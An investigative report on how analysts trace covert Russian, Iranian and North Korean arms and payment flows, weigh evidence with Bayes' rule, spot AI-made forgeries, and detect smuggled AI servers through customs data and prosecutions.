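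The US Treasury's April 2024 sanctions notice, *Treasury Targets Networks Facilitating Illicit Trade and UAV Transfers*, confirms the outline of the deal but few of its details.

| Detail | Leaked files | US Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Seller | Sahara Thunder | Iran's defence ministry, with Sahara Thunder as its front |
| Quantity | 6,000 in two and a half years | Thousands a year, under negotiation in late 2022 |
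| Price per drone | $375,000 asked, $193,000 agreed | Not given |
| Payment through the UAE | $27.2 million for steel | Millions of dollars |
| Payment in gold | 1.8 to 3.9 tonnes | Not mentioned |

The Treasury published this notice less than three months after the hackers released the files, and didn't identify its sources. The Treasury may have had its own bank records or relied partly on the hacked files. The documents leaked from the Russian side in 2023 are better independent support for the size of the deal, because they came out before the hack. They put the cost somewhat higher, at 115 to 130 billion roubles.

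The prices per drone and the amounts of gold come only from the Iranian files. Defense One reports that someone had deleted much of the files' metadata, which removed one of the usual ways to verify them.

### Two tonnes of gold, or nearly four

The files contain two documents that give a weight of gold. One is a handwritten form dated 16 March 2023 for the delivery of 1,788,402.2 grams at $58.32 a gram:

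1,788,402.2 × $58.32 = $104.3 million

The gold price slightly supports the form's authenticity. It equals $1,814 per troy ounce, about what gold cost at the end of February 2023. By 16 March gold cost more than $1,900. The form therefore seems to use the price from 27 and 28 February, when the two sides signed an agreement on paying in gold. A forger could have looked up the February price, but would have had to think of using it.

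The other document is a contract dated 5 April for 2,067,795.9 grams. C4ADS could not tell whether this contract added to the March delivery or replaced it.

| Interpretation | Gold | Value at $58.32 a gram | Share of $1.75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the March delivery took place | 1.79 tonnes | $104 million | 6% |
| The April figure replaced it | 2.07 tonnes | $121 million | 7% |
| The April figure was additional | 3.86 tonnes | $225 million | 13% |

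News reports often treat the question as settled without evidence. Komersant's *Gold for drones, crypto for airports* (2025) adds the figures, and *How Iran and Russia Trade Nuclear and Drone Technology to Bypass Sanctions*, from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, gives a total of two tonnes by summer. NV's *Russia paid Iran $100 million in gold for Shahed drones* (2025) is more careful and notes that nobody has confirmed the April delivery. Turan's *Russia paid Iran 'in gold bullion' for drones* relays a much larger claim, that Russia paid nearly $2 billion in gold, but even $1.75 billion worth would have weighed 30 tonnes.

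Customs data can't show which of these versions is correct. Sayari's *Russian Gold Trading Report* (2024) cites a Reuters analysis of Russian customs records in which the UAE, China and Turkey took 99.8 per cent of gold exports after the invasion. Those records end on 3 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the form. Later records might not settle the question either, because two governments can fly gold between them without a commercial customs entry.

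### The company in Dubai

The two sides also used banks, with a third company in between. In a contract addendum of 28 February 2023, which WikIran published, Alabuga is the buyer, Sahara Thunder is the supplier and Generation Trading, a company in the UAE, receives the money. The files describe the route:

1. Alabuga's subsidiary, Alabuga Machinery, wires dirhams, the Emirati currency, to Generation Trading's account at the Dubai branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank.
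2. Generation Trading can then move the money to Sahara Thunder's account in Iran.

Because the payment is in dirhams, it doesn't have to pass through an American bank. Someone with only a record of the transfer to Dubai would see a Russian company paying an Emirati trader.

The only large sum that C4ADS gives for this route is 100 million dirhams ($27.2 million) for rolled stainless steel and steel wire. At roughly $3,000 a tonne for ordinary stainless sheet, that would buy about 9,000 tonnes, which is surprising because all 6,000 drones, at about 200 kg per Shahed, would weigh only 1,200 tonnes. The steel may have been an expensive grade or intended for factory equipment, or the invoice may have described something else as steel. In a separate leak, WikIran found invoices for similar products from 2020, which suggests that Generation Trading either had a real steel business or had used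 steel as a false description before.

Together, the gold and the steel payment total between $131 million and $252 million, at most about 14 per cent of the contract. Seltzer and Caves report that, according to the EU, the Russian state bank VTB helped finance the deal. VTB is therefore a likely source of money, but the published documents don't show whether or how Russia paid the rest.

Company registers became more useful after the sanctions. C4ADS found in Iranian corporate records that Sahara Thunder had changed its name to Bani Tejarat Kousha. By April 2025 the company was being wound up. Anyone who searched later trade data for only the old name would have missed it.

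### Oil as payment

Russia may have paid North Korea partly in oil, which needs no bank transfer. Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, in *Blood and Oil*, reported in March 2024, with the Financial Times, that North Korean tankers had begun loading at a Russian port. The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) explains how the Open Source Centre then estimated the amount:

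1. Analysts found 43 visits by North Korean tankers to Vostochny between 7 March and 5 November, all with AIS switched off.
2. They looked up how much each tanker could hold.
3. They compared images of the ships arriving and leaving. A loaded tanker sits lower in the water, and in most cases the images were clear enough to show the difference.
4. They judged that the tankers left about 90 per cent full, and added up the loads.

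The total was more than a million barrels, or about 23,000 per visit. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement from pictures, but the conclusion that Russia broke the UN limit of 500,000 barrels hardly depends on it. The tankers would have had to leave less than 45 per cent full to stay within that limit.

Any visits the analysts missed would raise the total. They recorded none in August, when cloud covered the port all month. At the average rate for the other months, they would have seen about six visits, carrying another 140,000 barrels. According to the MSMT, the deliveries that governments reported to the UN for 2024 came to about 300,000 barrels, only about 60 per cent of the limit.

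Showing that the oil paid for weapons is harder. Britain's foreign secretary and several former UN investigators told the BBC that it did, although one of the investigators sits on the Open Source Centre's board. The timing fits, since the first recorded oil delivery came seven months after the arms shipments became known. But North Korea had exceeded the limit every year since 2018, long before it sent shells to Russia, so excess oil alone is not a sign of payment for arms.

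The oil was also worth far too little to have been Russia's full payment. At an assumed $100 a barrel, a million barrels would be worth $100 million. If North Korea shipped 3.2 to 4.4 million rounds in 2024, the estimate that best fits the shipping evidence, that comes to about $23 to $31 per round. A new artillery shell costs hundreds of dollars at least. Russia must have paid in other ways too, unless North Korea gave most of the ammunition away or sold old stock for almost nothing.

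### Banks that hide the payer

North Korea's rouble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia could have been one of those other ways, though the MSMT's information about them comes from a single participating state. Banks normally pay each other across borders through correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. The Security Council has forbidden such links with North Korean banks since 2016, unless its sanctions committee approves them.

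The accounts date from November 2023, two months after the container shipments began. The timing is consistent with payment for shells, but also with ordinary trade or the wages of North Korean workers in Russia. The MSMT does not report the accounts' balances or transfers, or how much money passed through the companies that helped arrange arms shipments.

Russia's import payments have become harder to follow as well. *Rosneft* (Robert Lansing Institute, 2026) describes leaked files from A7, a Russian payment company, and reports that oil export revenue supplied the foreign currency to pay for imports, including military goods. *The money starts as bags of cash in a Moscow market* (Zoria, 2026) reports that A7, which a Russian defence bank partly owns, hides the origin of money before it reaches foreign banks.

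Pooling money in this way hides which importer paid which supplier. Suppose ten Russian importers each pay $1 million into a pool, which then pays 30 suppliers abroad. The suppliers' bank records would show only the pool as the payer. To match an importer to a supplier, investigators would need the pool operator's ledger, which outsiders are unlikely to see unless it leaks.

### Cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every transfer. It shows addresses, amounts and times but no names, so analysts try to work out which addresses belong to the same owner. Their methods depend on the currency:

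- A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once. The sender needs the secret key to each, so one owner probably controls them all.
- Stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, usually move from one address at a time. Analysts look for shared habits, such as addresses that get money for transaction fees from the same source or send funds to the same account at an exchange.
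- A name has to come from outside the ledger, for example from an exchange's customer records or a court filing.

These inferences can fail. Some services deliberately combine many users' money, which can make strangers look like one owner. The trail also ends when a broker exchanges the cryptocurrency for cash.

Tracing works best for thefts, because the victim can identify the address where the trail starts. North Korea stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025), which relays the second MSMT report. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) gives a US government figure of more than $2 billion for all of 2025. VOA reports that North Korea has converted all the proceeds of the largest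 theft, $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, into ordinary currency, and the cryptocurrency ledger can't show what that money bought.

The MSMT's one claim about arms, as quoted by The Star, is that North Korean officials used stablecoins in procurement, including "the sale and transfer of military equipment". The quoted passage gives no buyer, amount or address, so it doesn't connect any payment to the shells that went to Russia.

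The evidence on the Iranian side is even thinner. C4ADS found a leaked email in which Safiran, an Iranian airport services company, offered to accept the stablecoin Tether from Belarus for services during a state visit in March 2023. Komersant turned this into a report that Russia pays for drones with cryptocurrency. The Sahara Thunder files mention only gold and bank transfers.

### Missing, false and ambiguous records

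Customs records contain what traders declare, which may be false. A drone shipment declared as "Dolphin 632" motor boats, the project's code name, would look harmless in customs data. The Middle East Forum also reports that Generation Trading issued backdated invoices.

Shipments of cash sometimes leave customs records, and comparing weight with value can expose some false entries. United24 Media's *Russia Secretly Shipped $2.5 Billion in Cash to Iran* relays a Telegraph report, based on customs and trade records, that a Russian state bank sent Iran's central bank almost five tonnes of banknotes in 2018. A $100 bill weighs about a gram, so $2.5 billion in $100 bills would weigh 25 tonnes. In 500-euro notes it would weigh a little under five tonnes, so the figures are plausible if most of the cash was in large euro notes.

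Governments can withdraw trade data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, and American importers can ask customs to keep their names off public shipping records. Investigators then depend on the trading partner's records or on leaked copies that may be incomplete. A sudden fall in a company's recorded imports may mean that the company stopped buying or that the data seller lost its source. The KB Navis example is less open to this doubt because the same data show its purchases from Europe stopping and its purchases from China rising.

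Even a genuine payment record may not show what the money was for. *Did Russia Pay Iran for Shahed Drones With Nuclear Technology?* (Lautman, 2026) describes the Molfar Institute's investigation of leaked Alabuga payroll records. Molfar found payments to two people with backgrounds in the nuclear industry, and raised the possibility that Russia had given Iran nuclear technology in return for drones. If the records are genuine, they show only that the factory paid these two people. Engineers change industries, and a drone factory that struggled to fill specialist posts had reason to hire them. A contract describing their work would be much stronger evidence than their names on a payroll.

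## Combining sources and judging how far to trust them

A payroll entry, a container on a pier or a chip in a wreck seldom proves an arms transfer on its own. Investigators build a case from several clues, and the case is weaker if all the clues could be wrong for the same reason.

### How clues add up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should change someone's mind. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the clue is if a claim is true than if it is false:

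new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten voyages on some route carries weapons, so the odds that a given voyage does are 1 to 9. A ship then switches off its AIS, which weapons ships on this route do six times as often as others. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. Later, a satellite image shows the ship's containers at an ammunition depot. Suppose this is also six times as likely if they hold weapons. The odds then rise to 36 to 9, a probability of 80 per cent.

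A newspaper article that only repeats the first clue has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would have appeared whatever was in the containers.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One clue | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Two independent clues | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| One clue and two reports that repeat it | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The same clue and reports, wrongly counted as three independent clues | 216 to 9 | 96% |

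Many real clues partly depend on one another. Oil smugglers also switch off AIS and prefer secluded ports, so once we know that a ship has gone dark, its choice of a secluded port is weaker evidence of weapons. If that choice is only 1.5 times as likely for a dark ship with weapons as for one without, the odds that the ship carries weapons rise from 6:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50 per cent.

### Where the White House pointed

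The White House told outside analysts where to look when it named Najin, Dunai and Tikhoretsk in October 2023. But the ships appear in the images regardless of the announcement, so the images are largely independent evidence that ships were moving.

They are much less independent as evidence of the cargo. About a week before the White House named the ports, CSIS saw covered crates at the Tumangang rail yard and judged they probably held munitions. One of its main reasons was a news report that day in which an American official said North Korea had begun sending artillery to Russia. If the official was wrong, CSIS probably was too.

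An outside estimate can also depend on an official one. *Revived North Korean Port Aids Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (Herskovitz, 2023) quotes Joost Oliemans, who co-wrote a book on North Korea's armed forces, as suggesting that another half a million shells might have arrived in the previous six weeks. He seems to have extended a South Korean estimate of more than a million rounds since August. His figure could be mistaken for an independent estimate, but it would be wrong if South Korea's was.

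A tip can also make a site look more unusual than it is, because analysts have no reason to study similar ports that nobody named. CSIS partly avoided this at Tumangang by comparing the yard with five years of earlier images.

### Borrowed numbers

The Open Source Centre's total depends on an assumed mix of shells and rockets taken from Ukrainian sources. Oliemans provides a partial check on that mix. By December 2023 he had identified the same three types, North Korean 122mm and 152mm shells and 122mm rockets, among the ammunition reaching the front. He also found 120mm mortar rounds, which the Centre's mix leaves out. His list doesn't include the share of each type.

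Most of the MSMT's own figures come from an unnamed "participating state", which may not be the same government each time. A passage on North Korean workers mentions "another" participating state, so at least two contributed, but readers can't tell which claims come from the same government. Although eleven governments put their names to the report, any one figure may come from a single intelligence agency.

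Some of the footnotes also lead back to the MSMT's own members. To support its claim that Russia sent North Korea air defence systems, the MSMT cites a news agency report that quotes South Korea's national security adviser. South Korea belongs to the MSMT and may be the unnamed state that made the claim. The MSMT credits Ukrainian military intelligence with identifying North Korean anti-tank missiles, but the footnote cites the website of South Korea's intelligence service.

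### Debris, logs and admissions

All this would matter more if official claims were the only evidence. But a missile part that fell near Kyiv was marked with a year from the North Korean calendar, which faulty American intelligence cannot explain. The leaked ship logs come from Russian records, kept by people who were trying to hide the voyages. No single mistake would explain the government claims, the debris and the logs together. However, the logs are evidence of voyages and the debris is evidence of missiles, and neither shows what was in a particular container.

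The Russian and North Korean admissions of 2025 are narrower than people often assume. In April, both governments acknowledged that North Korea had sent troops to Russia. North Korea did so on 28 April, saying that Kim Jong Un had made the decision under the two countries' treaty. *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Lamson and Notte, 2025) adds that Russia began to acknowledge North Korean losses and that Putin publicly thanked North Korean generals on 9 May.

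According to these sources, the two governments admitted the deployment of soldiers but did not mention shells or missiles. The summary of the MSMT's report refers more broadly to "official confirmation of North Korean military support", but the body mentions confirmation only of the deployment. Still, the admissions make the governments' denials of arms transfers harder to believe, since a country that sends 11,000 soldiers to a war has little reason to withhold ammunition.

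### The Iranian missiles nobody has seen in use

The Fath-360 is an Iranian ballistic missile with a range of about 120 km. On 10 September 2024, the United States announced that Iran had delivered some to Russia. *Iran Said to Ship Missiles to Russia* (Davenport, 2024) reports that this was the first time Washington had confirmed any shipment of Iranian missiles to Russia. Iran denied making the delivery.

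The Iran Primer's *United States and E3 Sanction Iran Air* (2024) reproduces the official statements. The US Treasury said Russia had received the first shipment by early September and that its defence ministry had used the cargo ship *Port Olya-3*. Britain, France and Germany made the same accusation that day, and the G7 followed on 14 September. But Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said Washington had been sharing the underlying intelligence with its allies, so their agreement may add very little to the evidence.

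Public evidence about the ship appeared a day after the announcement. *Russian ship suspected of delivering Iranian ballistic missiles seen at Caspian Sea* (Lister and Mezzofiore, 2024) reports that a satellite photographed the *Port Olya-3* at the Russian port of Olya on 4 September. AIS had placed the ship at Amirabad in Iran on 29 August, and it later stopped transmitting. The dates leave enough time for the crossing, which is about 600 nautical miles and takes two and a half days at 10 knots.

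The sighting would also fit an ordinary voyage, since the ship had already made a dozen recorded visits to Amirabad and Anzali that year, about one every three weeks. Even if it carried only grain, there was roughly a one in three chance that it would make such a trip in any given week. The sighting therefore multiplies the odds of a missile delivery by about three at most. The multiplier is lower if the delivery could have happened in any of several weeks, and Reuters' *Iran excluded mobile launchers from missile delivery to Russia, sources claim* (2024) found that the ship had sailed the route several times since May.

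Comparing how low a ship sits in the water worked for the North Korean oil tankers but wouldn't help here. A Fath-360 weighs about 0.8 tonnes, so even 225 of them would weigh only about 180 tonnes, a small load for a ship that can carry thousands.

The number of missiles is uncertain too. RBC-Ukraine's *Satellite images capture vessel that may have delivered Iranian missiles to Russia* (2024) gives 225 and cites one Ukrainian source. Army Recognition's *Satellite images show Russian ship allegedly delivering Iranian ballistic missiles* (2024) gives about 220 and cites "Ukrainian sources". Both articles retell the same Sky News report, so they count as one estimate. Landay and Saul, for Reuters in May 2025, report a higher figure from General Christopher Cavoli, the top American commander in Europe. Kyiv Independent's *Iran gave Russia over 350 Fath-360 missiles* reports a figure from Ukraine's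 military intelligence agency and a claim that an anonymous Western official made to Bloomberg.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Missiles delivered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US government | Withheld |
| September 2024 | Ukrainian source, through Sky News | 220 or 225 |
| April 2025 | General Cavoli | Over 400 short-range ballistic missiles, apparently Fath-360s |
| September 2025 | Lamson and Notte | Over 200 |
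| January 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Over 350 |
| January 2026 | Bloomberg's official | "Hundreds", plus nearly 500 other short-range ballistic missiles |

Later shipments could explain some of the differences, but none of these sources explains how it arrived at its number. The official who spoke to Bloomberg also dates the contract to late 2021, according to Chiu (2026) in *Iran Reportedly Sold $4B Worth of Arms to Moscow Since 2021*, whereas the Treasury dates it to late 2023. As for the 500 other missiles, Lamson and Notte found no evidence by June 2025 that Iran had sent Russia three other types of ballistic missile they considered.

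Some details became exaggerated as reporters repeated them. The Treasury named only the *Port Olya-3* as having carried the missiles. Eight months later, Landay and Saul wrote that, according to the United States, nine ships had delivered them. The Treasury and the State Department had sanctioned a total of nine ships on 10 September, but for their part in weapons shipments more generally.

An earlier report of missile deliveries was probably wrong. In February 2024, Reuters' *Iran sends Russia hundreds of ballistic missiles* cited Iranian sources who said shipments had begun in January. An American official told Reuters there was no sign of deliveries, and the Treasury later dated the first delivery to September.

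### What the missing debris implies

Ukraine's military intelligence told the Kyiv Independent on 26 January 2026 that it had not confirmed any launch of an Iranian ballistic missile against Ukraine. This statement is credible because Ukraine would have had good reason to show its allies the wreckage if one had been fired. Taleblu (2026), in *Iran's Support for Russia and Lessons Learned from Ukraine*, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that there was "still no battlefield evidence" of the missile's use.

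Heavy use of the Fath-360 is therefore very unlikely. Conflict Armament Research has examined about 7 per cent of the North Korean missiles that Russia has fired. If each Fath-360 had the same chance of being examined, the chance of identifying at least one wreck would be 97 per cent after 50 launches but only about 14 per cent after two. The real chances are probably higher, since Ukraine's own specialists examine far more debris. The agency did not rule out test launches inside Russia, which would leave no debris in Ukraine.

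The absence of debris is much weaker evidence against delivery, largely because the missiles may have arrived without launchers, as three anonymous officials told Reuters in September 2024. Breaking Defense's *What is the Fath-360* (2024) notes that the missiles don't fit Russia's existing launchers. In May 2025 the officials who spoke to Landay and Saul called delivery of the launchers imminent, and Iran dismissed the idea as absurd. Taleblu mentions a deal to send the launchers, but there is no public evidence that they arrived.

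Suppose someone was 90 per cent sure of the delivery in September 2024 (odds of 9 to 1). The chance of seeing no launches by January 2026 might be 60 per cent if Russia had missiles but no launchers, and 10 per cent if it had both. If Iran had delivered nothing, the chance would be 100 per cent.

- Without launchers: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1, or 84 per cent
- With launchers: 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to 1, or 47 per cent

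These percentages are illustrative, but they show that the absence of launches would cast serious doubt on the delivery only if Russia could have fired the missiles.

Reuters reported the missing launchers only 11 days after the American announcement, before there was a failed prediction to explain, so the claim is unlikely to have been invented as an excuse. But it comes from anonymous officials, and two outside experts, Fabian Hinz and David Albright, told Reuters they could not confirm it.

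Iran probably delivered a few hundred missiles to Russia, but almost all the evidence comes from governments that share intelligence with one another. The claim that North Korea supplied missiles also began as an American accusation, but Russia fired those missiles, so investigators had wreckage to examine. *Ukraine war latest* (Post, 2026) contrasts them with the Iranian missiles, which went unused.

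### What every method misses

Outsiders also tend to miss cargo that travels by air. The MSMT lists the tail numbers of six Russian aircraft that carried North Korean missiles and related cargo in November and December 2023, but it published the list only in May 2025. A plane that lands after dark and leaves before the mid-morning satellite pass won't appear in an optical image. Radar imagery might show the plane on the runway but not what is inside. The crew can also switch off the transponder, as a ship's crew can.

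Even when outsiders see the flights, they may not know what they carried. In February 2026 Iran International relayed a Financial Times report that a Russian cargo plane had flown from the northern Caucasus to the Iranian city of Karaj at least three times in eight days. The newspaper also had leaked documents on a sale of shoulder-fired air defence missiles to Iran. Taleblu gives the delivery dates in the contract as 2027 to 2029, so the flights carried something other than these missiles unless Russia delivered early.

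Technical advice involves no cargo. From 2023 Russian engineers helped Iran develop a supersonic cruise missile under a programme codenamed C430L. The Financial Times exposed the programme three years later using leaked letters, travel records and patent filings. The Levant Files' *Russia's Secret Missile Program Gives Iran a New Way to Threaten US* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Russia assisting Iran in development of supersonic cruise missiles* both summarise that investigation, so they aren't independent sources. There is no evidence that Iran has deployed a missile developed with this help, so there is no debris to examine either.

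Data transfers are even harder to detect, because a file of target coordinates, for example, never passes through a port or customs. If Russia sent North Korea data on its missiles' performance, as the MSMT reports, the only outward sign would be better accuracy, which improved manufacturing could also explain. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) reports that Russia shared intelligence with Iran during the 2026 war, which General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly confirmed.

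Small, valuable parts are usually discovered only when someone uses them. Taleblu describes a Russian anti-jamming device, Kometa, that investigators found in an Iranian drone fired at a British air base in Cyprus. According to the US Treasury, the Iranian firm Farzanegan sent sample engines to Russian cruise missile developers. A few samples can pass on a design without the repeated shipments that exposed the shell trade.

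These cases probably make hidden transfers look easier to discover than they are, because we know about a transfer only if someone leaked it, announced it or fired the weapons.

### Standards for evidence and wording

The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN guide for investigators, treats verification as three separate checks: who produced an item, whether its contents fit other evidence, and what its technical data show. It also recommends that investigators record where and when they found a file and store its hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one, but a match doesn't show that the file was genuine when it was collected.

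Military analysts often use the NATO "Admiralty" system, which grades the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. Information gets a 1 only if other independent sources confirm it. The Sky News figure of 220 or 225 missiles should get a poor grade however many outlets repeated it.

American intelligence agencies also use words of probability with fixed meanings. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The directive treats confidence separately, based on the quality of the sources, so an analyst can have low confidence in a judgement that something is very likely.

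If Blinken used the word in this sense when he said Russia would "likely" fire the Fath-360s within weeks, he left a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it wouldn't. The Pentagon's spokesman said only that Russia "could" do so, which gives no probability. Within hours, Blinken accepted a version of his prediction that left out the uncertainty. When a Sky News interviewer said he had told people the missiles were "going to be used", he replied, "That's right."

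Research groups and newspapers have no common scale for stating confidence, so readers have to compare the wording with the evidence. The Insider's *Russia agreed to supply Iran with at least 90 missile launchers* (2026) describes a production plan that Dallas Analytics, a private Ukrainian research group, says it obtained from a Russian design bureau. The plan lists launchers for a customer called K-10, which the group reads as Iran. The plan alone does not show that Russia agreed to supply the launchers or delivered any, so a more accurate headline would be "A Russian plan lists 90 launchers for a customer that may be Iran".

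### Forged images and documents

Forgers didn't need generative AI to doctor the photograph in the leaked Alabuga slides, but AI has made convincing fakes much easier to make. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify examined an AI-made picture of an American-built F-35 fighter supposedly shot down in the Iranian desert. The people near the jet were as big as the vehicles, and the sand showed no sign of a crash. Newer image generators make fewer such mistakes, so checking for visible errors is a poor long-term defence.

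A fake can also depict something that really happened. On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. A video of an explosion at the gate spread during the attack, and several news organisations used it. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that the video was AI-made and linked it to a covert influence campaign. Satellite images and witnesses confirmed the strike, but an investigator who relied on the video could still have been wrong about the time or place of an explosion.

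Satellite images can also be faked. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper, posted a picture that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The news agency AFP reported that researchers had identified it as an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The cars were in exactly the same places as in the original, which was about a year old. The best check on such a picture is another company's image of the same place and date. Those were harder to get that month because the satellite company Planet was delaying its images of the region.

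Genians, a South Korean security company, reported in September 2025 that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to help make a fake South Korean military identity card, which it attached to emails carrying malicious software. A fake arms contract would have to withstand much closer study than the card, which only had to fool the recipient for a moment.

Language models weaken one of the usual tests of a leak, which is whether its documents agree with one another. A forger once had to keep names, prices and dates consistent by hand across hundreds of pages. A model can now do much of that work, so internal consistency has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it used to. A leak is much better supported when it agrees with records a forger couldn't see or alter, such as an unpublished satellite image or a serial number on a wreck found later.

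## Detecting covert transfers of AI chips and servers

The shell trade was easy to discover because the cargo was so bulky. Moving it took more than a hundred voyages between the same few ports, and analysts could miss nearly a third of them and still follow the trade. AI accelerators take up far less room, and companies in most countries can buy them openly, so a covert buyer could move a useful number in a few ordinary shipments.

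### How many accelerators fit in a container

Accelerators usually travel inside servers. Dell's specification sheet *PowerEdge XE9680* describes a common type, which holds eight accelerators in a case 26 cm high, 48 cm wide and 101 cm deep. Manufacturers ship such servers in much larger protective boxes. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists the box for a similar server as 118 by 71 by 97 cm, weighing 191 kg with the pallet.

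According to DHL, a 20-foot container is at least 5.87 metres long, 2.35 metres wide and 2.33 metres high inside. Four boxes fit along its length and three across, in two layers:

4 × 3 × 2 = 24 servers

24 × 8 = 192 accelerators

| How the servers travel | Servers per container | Accelerators | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed | 24 | 192 | 4.6 tonnes |
| Boxed, in a container 3 cm longer than the minimum | 30 | 240 | 5.7 tonnes |
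| Without any packaging | 192 | 1,536 | 20.5 tonnes |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes bare servers stacked eight high, which nobody would do with machines worth $250,000 each. Even that load is within the container's weight limit of about 28 tonnes.

IStories and the Open Source Centre put the shell trade at 29,488 containers. Filled with boxed servers, those containers would hold about 5.7 million accelerators. The average voyage carried 263 containers, enough for about 50,000 accelerators. A single shipment of that size would have had a fair chance of going unseen, even on a route that satellite analysts were watching.

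A smuggler would have little reason to use such a route anyway. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs 1,250 servers, which would fill 53 containers. Boxed, they weigh about 240 tonnes, which three large cargo planes could carry. At $260,000 per server, a container of them is worth more than $6 million, so the cost of air freight hardly matters.

Port images and ship tracking are therefore close to useless for finding a covert transfer of chips. The 53 containers could go a few at a time through a busy commercial port, on ships that broadcast their positions for the whole voyage. Servers also don't need blast-proof pits at their destination, and those pits were the best visual clue to what the shell containers held. Images could still help check a tip about a particular warehouse or flight.

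### AI servers from India to Russia

Customs records have worked much better. In October 2024 Bloomberg used commercial trade data to show that a Mumbai drug maker, Shreya Life Sciences, was selling AI servers to Russia. The full account, republished by The Edge Malaysia, describes exports of 1,111 Dell XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, from April to August that year. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S.

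| What the records show | Servers |
|---|---|
| Imported into India from Malaysia, March to August 2024 | 1,407 |
| Exported by Shreya to Russia, April to August 2024 | 1,111 |
| Of those exports, listed with Nvidia H100 chips | 998 |
| Of those exports, listed with Malaysia as country of origin | At least 834 |

At eight chips per server, the 998 servers held 7,984 H100s. If the other 113 servers were also full, Russia received 8,888 accelerators in total, though some could have been other Nvidia models or AMD chips. Packed in boxes, all the servers would have filled only 47 containers over five months, or about two a week.

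A Dell subsidiary in India had ordered the imported servers from Malaysia, and another in Singapore supplied them. A sale within India leaves no customs entry, so the data don't show how the servers got from Dell's subsidiary to Shreya. The data also don't show who used the servers after the Russian traders received them. Dell said that it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and that its resellers must follow export controls.

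The investigators could search for the exact server model because the shipping papers listed it. The tariff code alone, 8471.50, would not have revealed this trade, because it covers many other computers. Shreya had little reason to hide the model, since India has not joined the Western sanctions and the sales were legal there. The trade was unusually open, although AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the servers as "smuggled". If the papers had listed "computer parts" instead, the same search would probably have found nothing.

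Other records made the trade look more suspicious. From January 2022 to August 2024, Shreya sold Russia $22 million worth of medicines, less than a tenth of what it earned from servers in five months. In September 2023, the United States sanctioned two companies that had handled Shreya's earlier shipments of computer hardware. Two months earlier, Shreya had stopped dealing with both and begun selling to Main Chain, whose director had previously run two small travel firms. A second exporter, Hayers Infotech, had its nameplate on the top floor of Shreya's offices, which is better evidence of a connection than a shared address at a registration agent. Together, Shreya and Hayers sold Russia $434 million worth of technology.

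The same approach has found chips going to China. C4ADS, working with The New York Times, searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for restricted chip models and the servers that hold them. A later study, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months, often as part of much larger contracts. As Kondi acknowledges, these totals almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

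### What exposed the larger schemes

American prosecutions and investigative journalism revealed the biggest known smuggling schemes. All of them supplied China, and none involved Russia, Iran or North Korea. They are still relevant because a smuggler supplying any of those three countries could use the same middlemen and disguises.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three, pleaded guilty to four counts that October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

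The indictment, as summarised in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, alleges that the servers went to a front company that could not have stored or used so many. It traces $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, and says more generally that most of the servers the company ordered went there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public. It is unclear what first made the agency suspicious.

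Smaller cases also depend on evidence that outsiders seldom see. According to a plea deal, the company Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s to China, few enough to fit in ten containers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner on allegations that are so far unproven. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists the methods prosecutors describe: companies that looked legitimate, transit through South-East Asia and false labels. One case includes an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

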